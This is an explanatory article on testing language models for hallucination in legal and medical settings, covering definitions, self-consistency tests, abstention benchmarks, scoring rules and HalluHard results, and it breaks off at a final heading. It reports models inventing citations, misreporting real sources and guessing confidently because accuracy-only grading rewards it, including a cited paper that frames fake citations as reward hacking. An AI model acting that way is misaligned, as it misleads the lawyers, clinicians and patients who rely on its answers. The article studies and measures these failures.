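# Testing language models for hallucination in legal and medical use

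## What counts as a hallucination and what a test can show

A large language model produces text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. Lawyers, doctors and the public now ask these models legal and medical questions, and the answers read fluently whether or not they are correct. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or that no available source supports. A lawyer who relies on one may cite invented cases in court, and a patient who relies on one may take a drug that harms them. Testing for hallucination means drawing out such errors before anyone depends on the answers, under conditions that let the tester recognise them.

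The main example in this section is the question "Does ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding in a patient taking warfarin?" Warfarin is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen is a common painkiller of the type called NSAIDs. The answer is yes. In *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, Britain's public health service, the NHS, advises patients on warfarin not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, because it increases the chance of bleeding.

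*Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (Grove and Schmidt, 2024) studied 51,794 patients in Denmark who had started an oral anticoagulant after a blood clot in the legs or lungs. Patients had 6.3 bleeding episodes per 100 person-years while using NSAIDs and 3.5 while not using them. After adjustment for other differences, the bleeding rate was 1.79 times as high with ibuprofen (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.36) and 4.10 times as high with naproxen, another NSAID. These figures pool several anticoagulants, but the European Society of Cardiology's announcement of the study named warfarin among them and reported a similar pattern of risk across the drugs. It is therefore well established that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, but the exact size of the increase is less certain, and a model that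 correctly says the risk rises can still misstate by how much.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This is sampling. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

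p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the first word of a model's answer to the warfarin question is "Yes" with a probability of 0.8 and "No" with a probability of 0.2. One user in five then gets the wrong first word, and the rest of the answer is likely to justify it. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "Yes" to about 0.94, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to about 0.67.

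At a temperature of 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated answers should be identical, but in practice they often differ. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces most of this to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference may change which one is picked, and the two answers diverge from there. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 and asks once therefore cannot assume that every user will get the same answer.

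A language model first learns to predict text. Post-training then adjusts it to follow instructions and answer in a useful form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common type of post-training, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the first model is trained further to produce answers that the second one scores highly. People do not always prefer the true answer, so determining how RLHF affects hallucination requires evidence.

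Retrieval augmentation, or RAG, uses a search system to find documents relevant to the question and add them to the prompt, without changing the model itself. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) recommend it where a model's training data may be incomplete or out of date. In their example, the system fetches Canada's current prime lending rate before answering a question about it. For the warfarin question, the search might return the NHS guidance.

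### False according to what

Whether a statement is a hallucination depends on what the tester takes as the truth. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe how the word's meaning has changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. In summarization, it meant any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once people began asking models open questions with no document attached, it came to mean a false statement about the world.

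Liu and colleagues propose making the standard explicit. The tester specifies a reference W, which may be a document, a database or the established facts, and a policy P for deciding which source prevails when sources conflict. Each claim c in the answer to a question x then receives a value T_{W,P}(x, c), which is true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim has the value false.

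Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on the reference used to check it. If a user supplies the NHS guidance on warfarin and asks for a summary, the model might add that naproxen roughly quadruples the bleeding rate. The guidance does not mention naproxen, so the answer fails as a summary. The added claim is still defensible when checked against the medical literature, because Grove and Schmidt reported about that figure. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, follow common usage and call such an addition an extrinsic hallucination and a contradiction of the source an intrinsic one.

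Researchers disagree somewhat about how to classify claims that nobody can confirm or refute. Liu and colleagues would mark them as unknown and not automatically count them as hallucinations, whereas Alansari and Luqman use a definition that includes content "unsupported by external evidence". The wider definition is more useful for law and medicine because a reader cannot safely act on a dose or a legal rule that has no traceable source. Its drawback is that whether a claim counts as a hallucination depends partly on how thoroughly the tester searched for evidence.

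Evaluators also have to split an answer of any length into atomic claims, single statements that someone can check, before they can judge it. Take this invented reply: "Yes, ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, by about 80 per cent, and paracetamol is safe at any dose." It contains three claims. The first agrees with the NHS, and the second agrees with the Danish figure, at least for anticoagulants as a group. The third is false. The NHS regards paracetamol as safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain, but warns that taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, for longer than a few days, may slow clotting. Evaluators must also preserve the answer's hedges when they split it, since "ibuprofen may raise the risk" is a weaker claim than "ibuprofen raises the risk".

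Four kinds of failure need to be kept apart, because they take different evidence to expose. The replies that follow are again invented.

- **False statement.** The model answers that ibuprofen carries no extra risk with warfarin. A tester who has the right answer needs nothing more.
- **Source that does not exist.** The model correctly answers yes, but attributes this to a journal article that nobody ever wrote. The medical claim is true and the citation is false. This is a reference failure, and a search of the journal's index will find it.
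- **Real source that does not support the claim.** The model cites Grove and Schmidt's study as evidence that ibuprofen quadruples the bleeding rate. The study exists, but the fourfold figure belongs to naproxen. An index search will not catch this content failure; someone has to read the study.
- **Contradiction.** The model answers yes to one user and no to another. At least one of the two answers is false, and the tester can conclude this without knowing which.

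Reference failures and content failures are together called grounding failures. They matter even when the claim is correct, because a lawyer or doctor who checks the citation will find either no source or a source that says something else.

### Errors that vary and errors that stay

A model may give a wrong answer every time a user repeats a question, or only some of the time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, illustrate the second case with a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D, depending on random sampling. They distinguish this from consistent errors, which can occur, for example, because the training data contained a common misconception or because the model's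 reasoning fails systematically.

A model that gives the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated may still answer correctly when the question is reworded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions from two public collections. When a model answered a question wrongly, the researchers reworded it in up to 30 ways that gave no hints, and also varied the instructions and the sampling settings. They classed an error as recoverable if any of these attempts produced the right answer. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were recoverable and 36% were not; in the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

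The 62% can overstate what the models knew, because an error counted as recoverable if even one attempt gave the correct answer. For the typical recoverable question, the models were right on only 17% (Gemma) or 13% (Llama) of the paraphrases. Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse, because a model guessing at random on the warfarin question would soon answer "yes" and appear to have known the answer all along. Kim and colleagues point out that the figure for steady errors is an upper limit, since a further paraphrase can turn a steady error into a recoverable one but never the reverse.

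The word "confabulation" has conflicting meanings in this area. Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that vary, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording corrects, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. "Varying" and "steady" are safer terms, as long as one also states whether the tester varied only the random draw or the wording as well.

Abstention, where a model declines to answer or states that it does not know, is not hallucination, because it gives the reader a warning. Kim and colleagues found that research papers often don't make this distinction. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, although 23 of the 24 authors who answered a survey thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty.

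When they added an instruction inviting the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of steady errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share classed as uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The drop may overstate the improvement, because the classification applies to the question rather than to each reply. If a model gave a confident false answer to the original wording but abstained under some other instruction, the question could still be classed as uncertainty. A user who asked in the original wording would have seen only the false answer, which for legal or medical purposes is a hallucination. Seven detectors that look for signs of uncertainty missed half of the remaining steady errors on average, though results varied widely between detectors.

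### The families of test

Pesaranghader and Li sort detection methods by whether they require a known right answer. This distinction matters in practice because, in specialised work, an expert may need an hour to establish the right answer, or it may not exist yet. The table applies the same distinction to tests that a person can run from outside the model.

| Test | Applied to the warfarin question | What the tester needs |
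|---|---|---|
| Check against a source | Compare each claim with the NHS guidance | A document or a known right answer |
| Repeat | Ask the identical question ten times | Only the model's own answers |
| Reword | "Is a patient on warfarin more likely to bleed after taking ibuprofen?" | The model's answers, and wordings that really are equivalent |
| Negate | "Is it true that ibuprofen does not raise the risk of bleeding in a patient taking warfarin?" | The model's answers, and the rule that the two must be opposed |
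| Change a detail | Replace ibuprofen with low-dose paracetamol | Knowledge of whether the answer should change |
| Plant a falsehood | Mention an invented trial in which ibuprofen prevented bleeding | A detail that the tester knows to be invented |

Repeating, rewording and negating a question all measure self-consistency, the agreement among a model's own answers. Testers can use these methods even on questions to which nobody has the answer. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a model can also be consistently wrong. A model that wrongly answers "no" to the warfarin question every time will pass the repetition test. It can also pass the other two tests by answering "no" to each paraphrase and "yes" to the negated question.

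A check against a source can catch that steady "no", but Alansari and Luqman describe such methods as extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside knowledge. The NHS guidance, for example, settles whether ibuprofen raises the chance of bleeding but gives no figure for the increase, so a claim of 80 per cent would be marked as unsupported. The NHS last reviewed the guidance in April 2022 and had set the next review for April 2025. The delay probably does no harm for a drug interaction this well established, but for a newly licensed drug, or a statute amended since the last review, it could make a correct answer look like an error.

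Changing a detail in the question can reveal a fault that all of these checks miss. Suppose a model answers "yes, the risk rises" whenever a question contains the words "warfarin" and "bleeding". Its answer to the original question is correct, stays the same each time the tester asks, and is supported by NHS guidance. The fault appears only when the tester replaces ibuprofen with low-dose paracetamol and the answer doesn't change. The tester also needs to change a medically irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, to check that the answer stays the same. Planting a falsehood tests whether the model objects to it. If the question assumes an invented trial in which ibuprofen prevented bleeding, a sound answer challenges the trial. A model that recommends a dose based on that trial has failed, even if it always answers correctly when the falsehood is left out.

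## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

The results of all these tests depend largely on which questions the tester chooses. A model that answers the warfarin question well may still invent a dose for a drug that doctors seldom prescribe. The tester must also decide how to score each answer, and in particular whether "I don't know" should score better than a wrong answer.

### Building the question set

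The best questions to start with are those that people will really ask. A hospital pharmacy could draw a random sample from its log of enquiries, after removing patients' details, and a law firm could do the same with its research requests. The error rate on a random sample estimates the error rate in use. Such a sample will contain few obscure or unanswerable questions, so the tester should add some and report their results separately.

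To cover both rare and well-known facts, the tester needs a measure of how well known a fact is. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used a score for the importance of each Wikipedia page as a rough guide to how often its content appears in training data. They sorted pages into ten bands, took 500 from each, and had a language model write one question per page. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on the obscure pages. Llama 3.1 405B hallucinated at a fairly steady rate across the bands but declined to answer more often on the hardest one. A legal test could make the same comparison between landmark judgments and rulings that only one or two websites mention.

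Some questions have no answer that a model could properly give. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled over 35,000 of them in *AbstentionBench* and describe six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, it depends on personal opinion, the facts supplied lack a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They also turned ordinary mathematics and science problems into unanswerable ones by deleting everything before the final question. A medical tester could do the same by removing the patient's kidney function from a dosing question. The model should give a dose for the complete version and ask for the missing result in the cut one. Using both versions also reveals whether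 a model declines everything.

Questions about things that do not exist are easy to produce in bulk. Bang and colleagues mixed words from the names of real medicines and species, then checked databases to make sure the new names were unused. They also had models invent businesses, events and products, and searched the web for each name. Questions about invented things need to be paired with questions about real ones. Google's Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so their refusals on the invented ones did not show that they could tell the difference.

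Questions written after a model's training data ends can be about old facts or later events. The model may have learned the answer to a new question about an old fact, but it cannot have memorised the question itself. A question about a later event, such as last month's amendment to a statute, has no answer in the training data, and a model without a search tool should say so. A legal test should mark an outdated answer as false even if it agrees with the training data, because a client who relies on a repealed rule is just as badly off either way. Bang and colleagues would not call such an answer a hallucination, which is reasonable for someone studying how models learn.

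*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) combines several of these kinds in one benchmark, with questions that are invented, too recent, hard to find an answer to, or missing necessary context.

### Leaked questions

Much of a model's training text comes from the public web, where test questions and their answers also appear. A model that has seen a question in training may reproduce the answer without being able to answer a similar question. If a share L of the questions has leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on new questions is a, then its score is

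L + (1 − L) × a

If a model's true accuracy is 60%, but 30% of the questions have leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly, it scores 72%, and its apparent error rate falls from 40% to 28%. Bang and colleagues report that TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions, no longer separates models well because it has entered training data. They also found wrong answers in its answer key.

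Their remedy is to generate new questions for every evaluation. Across three newly generated sets of 5,000, results varied by about one percentage point or less on average, so scores from different sets remain comparable. The answer key is less reliable. A language model wrote it, and 97.2% of the answers in a checked sample were correct. Because nearly 3% of the key is wrong, evaluators can't use it to show that a model errs 1% of the time unless people also check the grading. For a small legal or medical test, it is probably better to have experts write the questions and keep them private. Comparing scores on private and published questions of similar difficulty can show whether leakage is likely.

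### Why models guess

Poor scoring can favour the wrong model even when the questions are new and well chosen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper largely from OpenAI, that models state falsehoods partly because of how they learn to predict text (pretraining) and partly because of how benchmarks grade them.

The argument about pretraining assumes that the training text contains no errors. It divides all plausible statements into a valid set V and a false set E, and then imagines a yes-or-no task: half of the examples are valid statements from the training distribution, half are false statements picked at random, and a classifier must say which are valid. Any language model can serve as the classifier, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues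 prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and their probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data. A model with no information about it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, where 364 is the number of false dates, so the model labels every date false. That is wrong for the true date, which makes up half of the examples, so the classification error is 1/2. With δ equal to zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 363/364 for a model that always names a date, slightly below the actual rate of 364/365.

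For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound. The model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much was still unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

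The bound fits some legal and medical errors better than others. It fits errors about a ruling that only one website reports, since such a ruling resembles an obscure birthday. It fits invented references less well, because models often produce them even though published articles usually appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles compared with a database. Both bounds also apply to the model before post-training, which could in principle teach it to decline to answer.

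The second argument explains why post-training has not fully done so. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might rate that response below an answer with factual errors. Developers compare and select models by such scores, so a model that guesses has an advantage.

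The 2026 article compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

### A rule that makes abstaining worthwhile

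Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and scoring as follows:

- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

A model with a probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and for t = 0.75 it costs 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the latter, but its formula gives 3.)

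For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If a model is 95% likely to be right, answering earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. At 90% the average is exactly zero, and at 80% it is −1. Under this rule, GPT-5-mini scores about −171 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini about −671, which reverses their order. Both would have scored higher by declining every question.

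Neither model was told about that penalty before answering. The team therefore recommends stating the scoring in the prompt, and in February 2026 it tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

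The same experiment shows how scoring by accuracy discourages the use of a safety measure. The measure was to have each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. Under the usual prompt, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. But when the same answers were scored with a one-point penalty for errors, it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a tester of a legal or medical tool should also run the questions without one. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, but a medical test may need to weight them by how much they could harm patients.

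### Objections

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the claim that grading causes hallucination. It argues that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can only guess because it must always produce a continuation. The premise about the architecture is correct, but "I don't know" is also a continuation. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions under the ordinary prompt and on only 1.5% when the prompt said that abstaining would earn no credit. Incentives can evidently affect how often a model abstains, at least when they are stated in the prompt.

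Another objection is that better grading cannot solve the problem because hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, replies that a model can abstain when uncertain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with a true function, so an abstention would presumably count as one too. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no false statements, though it may not be of much use.

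It is still unclear how much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, because the model is about equally unable to retrieve either but the honest reply differs. The February 2026 experiment does not settle the question either. It shows which behaviour the scores favour, but developers may have had other reasons for training models that rarely abstain. The scoring rule is worth using either way, since a wrong answer does more damage than a missing one in a clinic or a court.

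### Whether models decline when they should

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on answerable questions from Wikipedia and on invented names. Results on the two tests can differ widely, as they did for four of the models.

| Model | Declined answerable questions | Wrong when it answered | Right, out of all questions | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
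|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 66% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% | 20% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 95% | 78% |

GPT-4o's accuracy is 21 percentage points higher than Llama 3.1 405B's, but it gave wrong answers to about 43% of all the questions, compared with about 12% for Llama. If each wrong answer loses a point, Llama 3.1 405B scores 20 points per 100 questions and GPT-4o scores 9. Llama 3.1 8B did well on invented names mainly because it declined nearly everything, including 83% of the questions it should have answered.

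Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on their unanswerable questions and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did worse. The researchers compared two of them with the models they were built from and found that the extra training cut abstention by 24% on average. Letting one of them write out more working raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

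The models' written reasoning often contained doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar, that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers don't tell the user. Testers should therefore grade the final answer, because a patient or client will act on it. They should also test with the finished tool's exact instructions, because a system prompt describing when not to answer made models abstain more often while adding few needless refusals.

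These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may decline to answer more often. The negative scores from February 2026 suggest that models were still overconfident, although SimpleQA contains only questions that have answers. Automatic grading adds some uncertainty, because the model that judged whether AbstentionBench replies were abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

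### How many questions are enough

Suppose a tool answers 300 questions without an error. If its true error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. An error rate much above 1% would make the result very unlikely, but a rate just below 1% is still compatible with it at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, if a tool makes no errors on n questions, the upper limit on its error rate at that confidence level is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

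A tool that receives 10,000 questions a day could therefore pass this test and still give about 100 wrong answers a day. The true number may be much lower, but this test cannot establish that. To show with the same confidence that the tool makes at most one error a day, the tester would need about 30,000 questions and no errors. If the tool answers 3 of 300 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 1%, but the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

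The 1% upper limit on the error rate after 300 apparently correct answers applies only to the kind of question tested. If the 300 consist of 60 questions of each of five kinds, the upper limit for any one kind, such as questions about rare drugs, is 5%. Ten rewordings of one question do not count as ten independent questions, since a model that has the fact wrong will probably fail most of them. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every error. If it misses one in ten, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

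## Checking each claim against a source

An answer about warfarin may contain a dozen statements, some true and some false, so a tester learns little from marking the whole answer right or wrong. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues proposed splitting an answer into atomic claims and measuring the share that a source supports. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues used web search to find the evidence. In their method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a language model writes a search query for each claim in each of five rounds, then decides whether the results support the claim. A language model that grades another model's answers in this way is called a model judge.

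SAFE's search service returns only snippets, the few lines that appear under a link. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) points out that snippets can lead a judge to reject true claims or accept false ones. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, the snippet will probably omit it and the judge will mark a true claim as unsupported. SAFE rejected a correct claim about rare particle decays for this reason, although the cited review article discussed them explicitly. A loosely worded snippet can also appear to confirm a false claim. For example, a snippet that put "ibuprofen" close to the Danish study's figure for naproxen might persuade a judge that ibuprofen quadruples the bleeding rate.

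Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the cited sources, and used it in HalluHard, a benchmark of legal, medical, research and coding questions. The judge checks answers claim by claim, except in coding, where it checks each answer as a whole.

### From an answer to an error rate

The tester must first split the answer into claims. HalluHard's prompt tells the model under test to cite a source for each factual claim, and another model then extracts the claims and their citations. It skips expressions of uncertainty and sources that the answer lists but doesn't use to support anything. Extracting only cited claims keeps the checking manageable, but it misses uncited ones. If an answer gives a well-cited account of ibuprofen and then adds, without a citation, that paracetamol is safe at any dose, the most dangerous claim goes unchecked. A medical tester should also extract the uncited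 claims and report them separately.

To save money, Fan and colleagues judged five randomly chosen claims from each answer. That is enough to estimate an average over many answers, but it will often miss a particular error. If one claim out of 20 gives a dangerous dose, a sample of five will include it only a quarter of the time. Checking every claim about a dose and sampling the rest would be safer.

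Next, a planning model searches for evidence. It writes a query, receives five candidate sources and decides whether to search again, up to five times. In each round it usually opens at most two web pages and one PDF. The software then selects the passages that seem most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words, and passes them to the judge. The judge gets much more than a snippet but not the whole of a long guideline or court opinion, so the selection can miss an exception stated elsewhere in the document.

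The judge then decides whether the cited source exists. Every detail in the citation must match a real record, including the year and any page numbers. In one case the judge rejected a real article on physics teaching because the answer gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. Errors like this are worth recording separately from invented sources, since a reader can still find the article.

A source that the judge cannot find counts as a hallucination, even though it may exist. The judge rejected a citation to *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a real decision of a US federal appeals court, because the online copies it found did not confirm the volume and page numbers. Material available only in subscription databases is likely to cause the same problem.

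Under the instructions, the judge does not count a claim as a hallucination if the source's site blocks access or returns an error. This is fair to a model that cites a paywalled journal, but a made-up web address also returns a "page not found" error, so the judge could miss some hallucinations under this rule.

If the source exists, the judge compares it with the claim, which fails unless the source supports every part of it. Suppose an answer states that ibuprofen raised the bleeding rate by about 80% in patients taking warfarin, and cites Grove and Schmidt. Their figure pools several anticoagulants, so a strict judge would fail the claim, though a lenient one might pass it. A true claim attached to the wrong source also fails. For the three subjects with citations, HalluHard's "hallucination rate" therefore measures grounding failures, and the share of false statements may be much lower.

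The rate itself is simple to compute:

error rate = failed claims / claims that the judge could verify

Suppose an answer about warfarin contains 12 claims. One cites an article that does not exist, and two give figures that are not in the NHS guidance they cite. If the other nine are supported, the failure rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%. If the judge cannot open the sources for two of those nine and leaves them out, the rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If a person with a subscription then opens the two sources and finds that neither supports its claim, the rate is 5 out of 12, or 42%. A test report should therefore state how many claims the judge could not verify.

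None of these steps detects an omission. An answer might state, with sound citations, that ibuprofen relieves pain and reduces inflammation but never mention the risk of bleeding, and its error rate would be zero. To catch this, an expert has to list in advance the points that a safe answer must contain. Fan and colleagues mention one benchmark, KnowMT-Bench, that checks for required facts in this way, but their own benchmark does not.

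### HalluHard's questions and results

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medicine and research papers and 200 on coding. Experts in each subject reviewed them. Most of the legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, and another 50 resemble past questions from the California bar exam. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions as open-ended exam questions based on published guidelines, such as those of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. One asks for the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment "according to authoritative guidelines". Few patients would phrase a question that way, so the results are a better measure of detailed, well-referenced writing than of everyday medical advice.

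Each conversation has three turns. After the first and second answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations. At five claims per answer and three answers per conversation, each model had up to 1,500 claims per subject. For coding, they used all 200 questions and failed an answer if it contained any invented package or function, or a wrong installation command. The coding figures in the table are therefore percentages of answers, while the others are percentages of claims, and the average mixes the two.

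| Model | Legal | Medical | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
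| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

These rates are very high, partly because of the strict rules and partly because of the questions. On LongFact, an older set of questions about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had error rates as low as about 1% without searching the web. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family, such as 71.8% on average for the full GPT-5 and 85.1% for GPT-5-nano.

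Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, from 60.0% to 30.2%, and cut its rate on medical questions by almost two thirds. But Opus did slightly worse on coding with search, and GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal questions went from 33.5% to 35.6%. That two-point increase is too small to show that search did harm, because all the claims come from the same 100 questions, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

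The amount of reasoning affected GPT-5.2 more than Opus on these legal questions. Without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. More reasoning also tends to produce longer answers with more citations, which gives a model more chances to be wrong. Testers can't assume that the highest setting is the most reliable, and should test with the setting the finished tool will use.

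For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the cited source failed the existence check. Subtracting that from the overall rate gives how often a claim cites a real source that does not support it.

| Model, research questions | Reference failure | Real source, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
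| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the reference failures for both models. But GPT-5.2-thinking still misreported its sources in nearly half of all its claims, almost as often as it did without search. Someone who checked only that each citation exists would have seen a great improvement in this model and missed the larger problem of misreported sources.

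Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often cannot open the PDFs they find, so they have a paper's title but little of its content. They also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedic sources considerably more often than GPT, which cited more research papers. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from using sources that are easier to report correctly, though a doctor might still prefer a guideline or a trial to an encyclopedia.

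Error rates rose over the three turns in law, medicine and research. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. On the research questions, the share of incorrect references from a model's first answers that appeared again later ranged from 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 (10 of 256) to 20% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166). Since most of the incorrect references did not reappear, copying is probably only part of the explanation. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model writing them was told to be specific. In coding, the error rate fell, apparently because later requests were narrower, such as fixing a single function. A tester who asks only single questions may underestimate the errors of a legal or medical tool that people use in conversation.

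### Rare facts and invented ones

High error rates on obscure material could mean that models make up an answer to any question, or that they partly know real but rare facts. Fan and colleagues tested this separately with 350 short questions. Some asked about real but little-known artworks and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One, for instance, asked for the DOI (permanent identifier) of a six-citation paper on Covid-19 plasma donors. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that do not exist. A further 150 asked about extremely obscure or invented details of history, geography and science.

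The models declined to answer more often when the artwork or paper was invented, and gave more wrong answers when it was real but rare. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title matches nothing in the training data, while a rare one appears there just enough to make a guess worthwhile. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that scoring rewards guessing whenever there is some chance of being right.

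GPT-4o accepted most of the species and medicines that Bang and colleagues invented, but it is an older model, and the invented names, built from parts of real ones, may have looked familiar. Either way, a tester who pairs real drugs or court cases with invented ones should include some rare real ones, or the model may look more careful than it is.

GPT-5.2 also declined to answer much more often with reasoning switched on, particularly on rare items, while DeepSeek's models declined less often. So the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues saw in reasoning models does not occur in all of them.

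### How far to trust the judge

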